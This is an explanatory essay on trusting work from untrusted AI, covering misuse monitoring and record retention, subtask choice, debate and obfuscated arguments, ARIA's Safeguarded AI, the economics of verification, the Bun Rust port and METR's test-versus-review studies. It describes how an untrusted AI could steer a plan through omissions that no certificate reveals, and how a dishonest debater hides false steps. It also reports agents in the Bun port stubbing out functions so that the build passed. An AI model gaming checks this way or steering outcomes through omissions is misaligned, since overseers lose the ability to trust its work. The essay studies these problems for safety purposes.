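Outside evidence is less encouraging. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that language models monitoring computer use were right 77 per cent of the time on average. Summarising in stages improved this by up to 13 per cent, but the monitoring remained unreliable. Among a million customers of whom 100 were malicious, even a monitor that was right 90 per cent of the time would flag 90 of the malicious ones and 99,990 of the others, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. Someone would have to pay for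 the reviews, and the innocent customers who were flagged would come under suspicion.

### The dispute over stored records

Finding patterns across requests requires keeping a record of them. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with its Fable 5 model for this reason, and many customers in regulated industries found it difficult to accept. In response, the company lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while automated systems search them for signs of misuse. Anthropic does not charge for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage and data transfers.

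Warnings go directly to the customer. That helps a bank with a rogue employee or a stolen password, but if the customer is the attacker, the warning is little use unless Anthropic also acts on it.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposes a similar system that gives the company a clearer role in enforcement. The customer controls the records or the keys to them. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of a suspected problem, which they can use to decide whether to act, and the customer can appeal by sharing more. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers in August. These designs resolve much of the privacy objection, but neither company's announcement gives a detection rate.

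Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models up to November 2026, still sets 30-day retention as the default for its most capable models. Eligible organisations that use the Fable models for internal work have a temporary option to have nothing retained. Real-time checks still run on each of their requests, but Anthropic no longer has the stored history it considers necessary for detecting some kinds of misuse by these customers.

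### Limits per customer

A limit can be much less intrusive. A provider that limits each customer to 50 requests about network security a month needs to keep only a running total and can delete the requests themselves. But the number of requests is a poor measure of danger, because a security company might need thousands and the hospital's intruder needs only three.

A customer with ten accounts also gets ten allowances unless the provider can link the accounts. Identity checks would help, but they add paperwork, reduce anonymity, and don't stop someone who uses another person's account. Anthropic describes an attacker who used a stolen access key for about three weeks. A limit would have counted the attacker's requests against the victim.

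Providers can instead limit who may use a model. Anthropic, for example, offers its Mythos models only to approved partners. This makes it practical to investigate each customer but shuts out many people with legitimate projects.

### Sharing records between providers

If the intruder gets the network diagram from one company's model and the staff rota from another's, neither company can see the whole project. In its 2025 report on the espionage campaign, Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude, and called for companies to share threat information. It now passes some intelligence to authorities and industry partners. OpenAI (2025) lists the Frontier Model Forum and the Tech Coalition among its industry collaborations.

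Sharing reports about known attackers is relatively easy and exposes few innocent customers. These reports help when one company has already recognised an attack, but if the diagram and the rota both looked harmless, neither company would have anything to report. To find the connection, the companies would have to compare requests that nobody had flagged, including those of ordinary customers.

That is the most serious privacy objection to any of these remedies, because a hospital that trusts one provider with its requests has not agreed to let that provider's competitors search them. The companies would also have to pay for a common system and work out which accounts belong to the same person. They could reduce the exposure by comparing encrypted identifiers and broad categories instead of full requests. But categories such as "network diagram" and "staff rota" would fit both the contractor's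 requests and the intruder's, so someone would still need to see more detail before deciding whom to stop.

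## Who should choose the subtasks when an AI answers them?

A customer who splits up a harmful project knows the whole plan, while each AI provider sees only pieces of it. When the hospital asks an untrusted AI to plan its security work, however, the AI writes the list of subtasks and the hospital has to work out what is missing.

Suppose the AI proposes ten subtasks and delivers a valid certificate for each. The subtasks include the firewall rules, the logins, the backups and a way to contain a break-in at the booking website. None covers the maintenance link that the infusion pump supplier uses to update the pumps. The supplier's technicians connect through a modem that bypasses the hospital's firewalls. An intruder who steals a technician's password can get in this way, even though all ten certificates are valid.

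### Certifying that nothing is missing

By presenting the ten subtasks as a plan for securing the network, the AI also claims that they are enough. If S₁ to S₁₀ are the ten specifications, this claim is a longer version of Zave and Jackson's formula:

K, S₁, …, S₁₀ ⊢ R

A machine can check it if somebody states R and K precisely. R might be that no outsider can reach the patient records, and K might include an inventory of every connection to the outside world. The checker would start from each connection in the inventory, follow every route that the ten specifications leave open, and confirm that none leads to the records. But this check also passes if the modem isn't in the inventory. Adding a subtask called "make a complete inventory" doesn't help, because the checker has no list of the real connections to compare the inventory with.

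Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar claim in their definition of guaranteed safe AI. They require the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, to allow for more than can really happen. The hospital could assume that every device might have a hidden modem, but that is an overapproximation, and Hatfield-Dodds doubts that overapproximations can be both sound and useful.

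Staff could look for undeclared connections by reading supplier contracts, scanning for radio signals and opening cupboards.

They could also make two separate inventories to estimate how many connections they have missed. Suppose the hospital's engineers list 40 connections, the AI lists 45, and 36 appear on both lists. The engineers found 36 of the AI's 45, or 80 per cent. If they found the same share of all the connections, the total is 40 / 0.8 = 50. The two lists together contain 49, so about one is missing. The estimate will be too low if both lists come from the same old network diagram.

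### Wasted effort or a steered outcome

How much damage a bad list of subtasks can do depends on whether a machine has checked the composition argument. In the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, agents wrote nearly all the intermediate statements, and a bad statement could only waste effort. The hospital gets similar protection if people it trusts have settled R and the inventory. If the AI's subtasks leave open a route that starts from a connection in the inventory, the composition proof fails and the hospital rejects the list.

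If nobody has checked the composition argument, the AI decides which gaps stay open, and it can do so without making a false statement in any certificate. If there are 40 sensible security measures and the hospital can afford ten, there are about 848 million possible lists, so the AI's choice of list can carry nearly 30 bits of information. Accepting only provably unique answers, as Ammann suggests, would not remove this influence, because the AI chose the questions.

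The AI has the same influence if a machine checks the composition argument against an inventory that the AI wrote, because the AI can leave the modem out of the inventory instead. The hospital therefore needs to settle the requirement and the world assumptions without relying on the AI, and then prevent the AI from changing them, much as Philipp froze specifications before agents wrote the programs. Who divides up the work matters much less after that.

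### Four possible choosers

In many projects, nobody can state the requirement and the assumptions about the world well enough for a machine to check the argument that the subtasks together meet the requirement. Whoever chooses the subtasks then has to rely on their own judgement.

| Chooser | Competence | Influence over the outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Know the building, the staff and the suppliers; may miss technical routes | The AI has little, unless it drafts the list for them | Weeks of skilled people's time |
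| The answering AI | May know more about attacks; knows the hospital only from what it receives | The AI can leave out whatever it likes | Lowest |
| Separate AI systems that propose and criticise | Similar knowledge, with more chances to notice a gap | Less for any one system, unless they cooperate or share a blind spot | Several times the computing, plus human review |
| A fixed standard | Covers problems that its authors had already met | The AI cannot remove a listed subtask, but can exploit gaps in the standard | Low for each project; high to write and update |

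In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argues for using separate AI systems in projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. Some systems propose plans for a goal that people set, and others criticise and compare the plans to help people choose. Different systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and deadlines. The systems are divided by role, not ability, so a very capable model could fill any role.

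This arrangement helps find omissions because people can check the ones a critic reports. If it reports a modem in the store cupboard, a porter can go and look, so nobody has to trust the critic. But if the critic reports nothing, the hospital learns very little, because the critic may be dishonest, or it may be a copy of the planning model and have overlooked the same thing.

Commenters on Drexler's proposal worried that people would slow the process down, and that parts of the system would compete for larger budgets even if each part was mostly well behaved. One defender estimated that the system would need 10 to 20 times as much hardware, and thought this worthwhile for companies that would be liable if something went wrong.

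A fixed standard could require every hospital to list its suppliers' remote connections and switch them off between visits. The AI could not drop that subtask, because the standard set it before the project began. But an untrusted AI can read the standard and look for dangers that the standard doesn't cover. Standards can also have large gaps for years. ISO 26262, for example, did not cover cars that brake dangerously when nothing is broken.

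The hospital could combine these choosers by treating the standard as a minimum, letting AI systems propose additions but no deletions, and having its own staff make the final decision. An unnecessary addition would then mostly waste effort if it only checked something, but one that changed the network could give attackers a new way in.

### The dispute over splitting hard problems

All four choosers need the project to have pieces that make sense separately. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, based a proposal called iterated amplification on the hope that even very hard problems can be split this way. Beth Barnes explains the procedure in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021):

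1. Train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks.
2. Give the person a larger problem and let them pass parts of it to the model.
3. Train a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together.
4. Repeat, with the newest model answering the subtasks each time.

Each round adds a level to the imaginary tree of people that the model imitates. If every person passes two questions to the level below, a tree with 20 levels contains about a million people. This approach is attractive because developers only need examples of what people do in a short time, such as ten minutes, and each person in the tree can ask for help in plain language. A person, or a model imitating one, chooses the subtasks at every level.

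John Wentworth argued against the idea in 2022, in an essay he described as deliberately one-sided. He said anyone who has worked in a company with more than a dozen people has seen how badly people divide up intellectual work. A lawyer and a business owner who knows what a contract is for will usually write a worse one together than an owner who also knows the law. Wentworth accepted that some work divides well, as on a production line, but argued that one important part that doesn't could defeat the whole method. He also thought a huge tree of subtasks would favour persuasive messages over true ones. Someone near the bottom might answer that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and others would pass the message up if it sounded convincing.

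Commenters replied that copies of one model would have fewer conflicting interests than employees. They added that the copies could all use an elaborate way of working together after learning it once, whereas a company has to train each new person. Wentworth found the second point persuasive but wanted people to test it. Another commenter, an engineer, supported Wentworth from experience. On his projects, the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes to change the software, so team members needed to understand one another's work.

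The engineer's objection is weaker against certified subtasks because the AI doesn't have to solve them separately. It can design the laser and the software together, then deliver a certificate for each, so only the checking has to be split.

### Ought's experiments

The research organisation Ought tested both kinds of splitting with people, and called the general idea factored cognition. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a relay in late 2018 with 103 programmers. Each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem before.

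The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans expected one person working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes. The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably because of a one-line bug that nobody found in their ten minutes. One participant recalled sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read what earlier players had written. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

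This is weak evidence that hard problems can't be split. The players had little practice, and their time was spread unevenly across the problems, only 25 of which reached more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans also did not run a proper comparison with people working alone. On one problem, the players quickly built on one another's work and got the right answer.

The later experiment is more relevant to certificates because it split the checking. Ought (2020) asked experts to read a film review and make a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. Each expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, each backed by quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against the smaller claims. Other participants judged one step at a time without reading the review or seeing the other steps. Ought accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely to be valid.

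With the best settings for combining the judges' scores, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the results. With another reasonable choice of settings, the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

In eight of those nine cases, the judges didn't notice that a piece of evidence was missing. For example, one false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations, and missing evidence can't be quoted.

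The hospital's list has the same kind of fault. Each of the ten subtasks looks sound when reviewed alone, but none mentions a modem. The experiment was small, and Ought's own researchers decided why each case had failed. They also listed complicated steps as a cause in eight of the nine cases. Still, the experiment suggests that reviewers need to be able to object in their own words, and that someone has to be responsible for looking for omissions.

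### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In a debate, two AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which is better. If the argument is too long to read, the debaters choose one disputed step, break it into smaller steps, and continue until the judge can decide. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests of this method with people playing all the roles.

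One early problem was that an argument could mislead even though every statement in it was true, as with the hospital's ten certificates. The honest debater had to choose a statement to attack, and none was false. To address this, Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round, asking which answer the statements really support. The honest debater can then attack the composition argument.

They found no solution to what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments with a few false steps that neither debater can locate. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody is known to have found its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it is prime picks a suitable number X and makes two claims:

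- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
- It has no other prime factor larger than X.

At least one claim is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one would be able to find the factors. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the range, almost every small claim the judge checks will be true. An honest argument can look much the same, even though all its claims are true.

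In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is far easier than finding its factors, so Barnes and Christiano don't expect the example itself to cause trouble. But they constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs, and could not distinguish them from honest ones. To build such an argument, the dishonest debater chooses a smaller claim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true, and treats it as settled. After doing this many times, the debater has enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

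Checking a few steps of a long argument at random is little help. If one of 10,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 100 has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search properly or would still hold with several mistakes in it.

Even when an AI can reach an answer in a short calculation, an argument broken into steps that people can judge may be too long for the AI to write out, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains. Formal proofs avoid this problem because it arises only when people have to judge the steps.

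### Replacing the search for the flaw with estimates

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a reply in 2025. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is false, but neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator can give every step a 99.9 per cent probability of being true. The prover can't win by challenging an estimate, because it doesn't know which step is false. The estimates add up to one expected mistake, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion.

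Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent. In earlier forms of debate, the honest side might have had to solve an impossibly hard problem. Their proof assumes that people can judge the smallest claims and that the true answer has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when its estimates are slightly wrong.

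An honest argument with 1,000 essential steps is unstable. If the steps are independent and the estimator gives each one a probability of 99.9 per cent instead of 100, the probability of the conclusion falls to about 37 per cent. The prover can object, but each estimate is wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point. Errors that small would hardly change the probability of a conclusion that needs only most of 1,000 independent measurements to be right.

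The claim that the hospital has closed every route into its network is closer to the unstable kind, since one forgotten modem makes it false. Overlapping defences would make it more stable, because an intruder would need several gaps at once. The proof also shows only that the estimator has a good strategy, and training might not find it. One researcher admired the mathematics but did not think the result should greatly change anyone's view of the problem, and called for more experiments.

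### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying for the most direct attempt to divide this work between people and machines. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. David Dalrymple designed the programme, and in a 2024 note added to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he wrote that he still considered it an open agency architecture. Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser.

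The programme's revised plan, published in May 2026 by Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, divides the work roughly as follows:

| Work | People | AI systems | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Decide which risks are acceptable; review the result | Help with drafting; point out unusual cases and hidden assumptions | Human judgement |
| World model | Contribute knowledge of the field; review the assumptions | Help to build and revise the model | Comparison with observations while the system runs |
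| Proof | Direct the work | Search for proofs and certificates, with many agents in parallel | A small, trusted checker |

Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need to review these most carefully. The plan includes tools for finding hidden assumptions, but the AI systems that help with the search could also influence what people find. One aim is for a small team to direct and audit a much larger group of agents. Another question in the plan is how people affected by a system should have a say in which risks are acceptable, since a proof cannot settle that.

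When the programme began in 2024, ARIA wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on such a system is less likely. General AI models also improved faster than ARIA had expected, so it moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled a second round of funding for uses such as energy networks and turned to cybersecurity instead.

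The programme was due to finish at the end of 2027. By May 2026, it had committed all its money for tools but still had some left for applications. A funding call that closed on 1 July sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to test those components by attacking them. The attackers could help with completeness if the rules let them look beyond the written specifications, as a real intruder would.

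## Does most of the value lie in the parts that cannot be checked?

Ammann expects people to concentrate on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over more of the proving. If most of a project's value lies in those parts, certified answers from an untrusted AI may not be worth much. But people who make this argument can mean that work nobody can check takes most of the effort, that it earns most of the money, or that a project is worthless without it.

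These claims can differ widely, as the hospital example shows. The hospital's technicians might spend months on firewall rules, logins and backups, while a porter needs five minutes to find the forgotten modem. The search takes almost none of the total effort and the porter earns an ordinary wage for it, but without it an intruder can still get in.

### Deciding what to build

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers, made the best-known case that the effort in software lies in deciding what to build. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides programming into essential and accidental work. Essential work is devising the concepts, such as what data a program holds and which algorithms it uses, and accidental work is expressing those concepts in a programming language and making them run on a real machine. The essay calls "deciding precisely what to build" the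 hardest single part of building software (quoted in Tilkov, 2004, *The Mythical Man-Month*).

Brooks pointed out that eliminating all accidental work would make programmers ten times as productive only if it took at least nine-tenths of their effort. The reasoning is the same as in Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl's work on parallel processors inspired. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

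1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose machines can check seven months' work in a ten-month project, and an AI does that work 100 times faster. The seven months shrink to about two days, but the other three months remain, so the whole project is only about 3.3 times faster.

| Share of the work that speeds up | That share 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
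| 70% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

In the ten-month project, uncheckable work took 30 per cent of the time before the AI helped and 98 per cent afterwards, even though that work was no harder than before.

Brooks's division between essential and accidental work also differs from the division between checkable and uncheckable work. Designing a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement is essential work, yet researchers have proved such protocols correct. No program can certify that other programmers will understand the names in a piece of code, though choosing those names is accidental work. Brooks presented his view of where the difficulty lies as a belief. That view supports the claim that specifications are hard better than it supports the claim that most hard work is uncheckable.

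### One weak task

The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory (1993) gives a reason to think that a small uncheckable part can matter a great deal. It is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product's value depends on the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together, much as a project's chance of success depends on the reliability of its parts. Ten tasks at a quality of 0.9 give a product worth about 35% of its full value. Perfecting nine of them raises this to 90%.

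In the model, certifying some tasks could also shift rewards toward skill at the rest. When nine tasks have a quality of 0.9, raising the tenth from 0.9 to 1 adds about 0.04 to the product's value. When certification has made the other nine perfect, the same improvement adds 0.10, about two and a half times as much.

But with the same numbers, using certificates to perfect the nine checkable tasks adds 0.55, after which perfecting the remaining task can add only 0.10.

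A task also doesn't hold most of the value just because the project would be worthless without it. If any of the ten tasks has a quality of zero, the product is worth nothing, so by that reasoning each task would hold the entire value. The hospital needs its firewall rules as much as it needs someone to find the modem. What a person can charge for an indispensable task depends on how hard it would be to get someone else to do it, and many people could find a modem in a store cupboard.

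### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that verification will become the bottleneck, with too few people to do it. More computing power keeps lowering the cost of having an AI do a job, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. They think this explains why the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools for short pieces of code, whose results people can check in seconds.

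Their model divides work into four zones, shown here with examples from the hospital.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: firewall rules with a certificate | Runaway risk zone: a plan that claims to cover every danger |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: fitting a new cable to an infusion pump | Pure tacit zone: judging whether tired staff will follow the new login rules |

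Catalini and colleagues expect more money to go to people who can verify an AI's work or accept liability for it. They also expect such people to become scarcer, because junior employees learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that AI is taking over.

This model is theoretical, and its assumption about the cost of verification is weakest where certificates exist, as in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A machine checks the certificate, so cheaper computing lowers the cost of verification too. Human time still limits how much of the specification and the assumptions about the world can be checked.

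Scarcity also raises experts' pay only if customers insist on verification. Catalini and colleagues warn that a company may profit from deploying unverified AI while other people bear the risk. If the hospital buys an unverified plan because it is cheap, the seller gets the money, and an expert who could have found the plan's gaps earns nothing.

### Value inside the modules

In *Design Rules* (2000), Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark argue the opposite on economic grounds, using IBM's System/360 as their main example. Its designers decided in advance how the processors, disk drives and other equipment would connect. Engineers could then improve a disk drive without redesigning the processor, and other companies could sell compatible drives.

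Baldwin and Clark treat each module as an option, because its owner can adopt a new design if it is better and otherwise keep the old one. Suppose a company redesigns an entire computer, and the change in its value follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of £100 million. If the company can reject a bad result, the attempt is worth about £40 million on average. If the computer instead consists of 25 independent modules that contribute equally to the uncertainty, each module's standard deviation is £20 million. Each attempt is then worth about £8 million, and the 25 together are worth about £200 million. The gain is five times as large because the company can keep the good modules and reject only the bad ones.

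If an AI cheaply supplied ten independent designs for each module, choosing the best would raise the total to about £770 million. Nearly all of that gain would come from work inside modules. To get that gain, the company would need tests that identify the better designs, and interfaces that stay the same when a module changes.

Somebody still has to choose the interfaces, and a bad choice could cancel the gains. But the company makes that choice once and can use the interfaces for many generations of parts. So the share of effort that goes into uncheckable decisions can fall as more projects use the same design rules.

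### Boeing's 787

Boeing tried to divide the work on its 787 aircraft in a similar way. It asked suppliers in several countries to design and build large sections, which its own workers would join in a short final assembly. Early sections arrived unfinished, so much of the suppliers' work moved to Boeing's factory. In 2009, a test that bent the wings of a full-size airframe revealed a weakness where the wings met the body, and Boeing had to reinforce the joint before the first flight. Boeing delivered the first 787 to an airline in September 2011, more than three years late.

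No airline could use the sections, however good each one was, until they formed an aircraft that could fly. This fits Kremer's model, but it is weaker evidence that the decisive work could not be checked, because inspectors can count missing parts and an ordinary engineering test exposed the weak joint. That test needed a nearly complete airframe, however, so Boeing learned of the fault only after it had built several aircraft.

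The delays don't refute Baldwin and Clark either, since their argument requires interfaces that designers understand well enough to fix in advance. The 787 was the first large airliner with a body and wings made mostly of composite materials, and Boeing was also giving suppliers more of the design work than before. After Boeing corrected the early faults, suppliers could build the same sections hundreds of times. The division of work eventually produced a successful aircraft, but the first ones were very expensive.

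### A million lines in eleven days

In May 2026, Claude agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, into the programming language Rust, relying mostly on automatic checks. Most of Bun was written in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to use Rust because its compiler rejects many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the work would have taken three experienced engineers about a year.

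He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time worked through the whole Zig program, which had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Two other agents reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and started on the tests.

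Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial enabling factor. On one Linux system, the suite made about 1.39 million checks. Within two days of the first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Eleven days after the project began, every test passed on all six platforms, and Sumner accepted just over a million new lines. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

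The tests missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. In one, a line of Zig checked a condition and also updated a list of files. The Rust line looked almost the same, but Rust removes such checks from the version it builds for users, so the update disappeared too. The developers' test builds kept the line and worked normally.

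An agent can also satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked the agents to make every part of the program compile, they replaced some functions with empty stand-ins. He had to change the reviewers' instructions to stop this, and later checked for himself that the tests were running and not being skipped.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used one of the company's models before its release, so he had reasons to present the project favourably. But his report that Anthropic's Claude Code had run on the Rust version since June has some outside support, because Willison found convincing signs of this in his own copy.

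In Brooks's terms, nearly all of this was accidental work. The concepts were already in the old program, and its developers had spent five years deciding how Bun should behave and recording much of that in tests. The port shows that checkable work can be very valuable once somebody has worked out the specification. Sumner says his team would never have done the port by hand, so the low cost of the checkable work made the project possible.

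### Passing the tests and being fit to use

New features do not usually have such a complete set of tests. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared automatic tests with human judgement of the same code. *Research Update* (2025) covers the smaller study, and *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers the larger. PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a program, and merging one means accepting it.

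| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18, from two open-source projects | 95, from three open-source projects |
| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Five, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Reviewers | METR's researchers | Four people who maintain the projects |
| AI changes reviewed | 15 | 296 |
| Main result | None was ready to merge | Maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed the tests |

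In the 2025 study, the agent passed the original developers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's changes, four of which had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three broke rules on formatting or data types. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one, about a third of what the original developers took for a whole task. Even if the agent's work took no time, these repairs would limit the speed-up to about three times. METR calls these estimates very rough.

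In the more careful 2026 study, reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also judged 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68 per cent, so a model with a rate of 34 per cent would score 50. On this scale, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below those from the automatic tests.

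This gap doesn't measure how much of the work is uncheckable. A linter can detect broken formatting rules, and a coverage tool can show which lines the tests never run. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects better instructions to fix many of the problems. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests written for one particular solution can reject other correct ones, although METR found this in only one of the 27 issues it examined.

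The 68 per cent figure is better evidence of a lasting limit. If experienced maintainers would reject a third of the human changes their own projects had accepted, no checker could agree with both decisions. The study's setup may have caused some of the disagreement, because the changes were old and the maintainers couldn't use their normal automatic tools.

### Seventeen times the code and 30 per cent more releases

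In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra coding from AI tools reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting website. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

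| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to later stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. In their model, extra code can replace very little of that effort. Suppose 70 per cent of a small increase in code would carry through to the next stage. If nobody put more time into that stage, doubling the code would raise its output by about 37 per cent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 49 per cent. Amdahl's law gives a larger gain for the same share because it allows people to shift the time they save to the slow part.

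They also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new products grew in three of them, but total use of new products in their first three months didn't grow in any. The new products may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data fit either explanation.

The figures support the idea of a bottleneck, but they are a poor measure of value. A release counts once whether it fixes a spelling mistake or contains the entire Bun port, and AI tools may write more code for the same task. The study also leaves out most software that companies use internally. Some of the work that delays a release can be checked, such as confirming that a program still runs on an older phone.

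### Whether the boundary moves

Some work goes unchecked only because nobody has written the check, and AI is making checks easier to write. After the Bun port, Sumner's team began fuzzing the code that reads files around the clock. The fuzzer has run that code 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed changes. A tool could also search for the mistake that deleted the list update, now that people know to look for it.

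AI tools are taking on later stages of the work too. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 per cent, and all three kinds of tool together raised them by 30 per cent. METR found that the main improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the automatic tests did not measure. METR thinks the gap between tests and human judgement is less likely to last if language models can learn to judge such qualities reliably.

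Other checks, such as drug trials, can't be completed until certain events have happened. A better simulation might have revealed the 787's weak joint before Boeing built the airframe, but engineers would have had to test the simulation against real joints before relying on it.

New requirements also keep appearing. Brooks observed that people who like a program try it on problems its designers never considered and then ask for changes. For each request, developers must decide again what to build, and they can't get the answer from the existing tests.

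An untrusted AI may also be able to do the work without being able to prove that the work is right. The agents that reviewed Bun's code found real mistakes, including one that would have freed the same memory twice, but they used the same model as the agents that wrote the code. Catalini and colleagues warn that such checking can create false confidence because the models may share blind spots.
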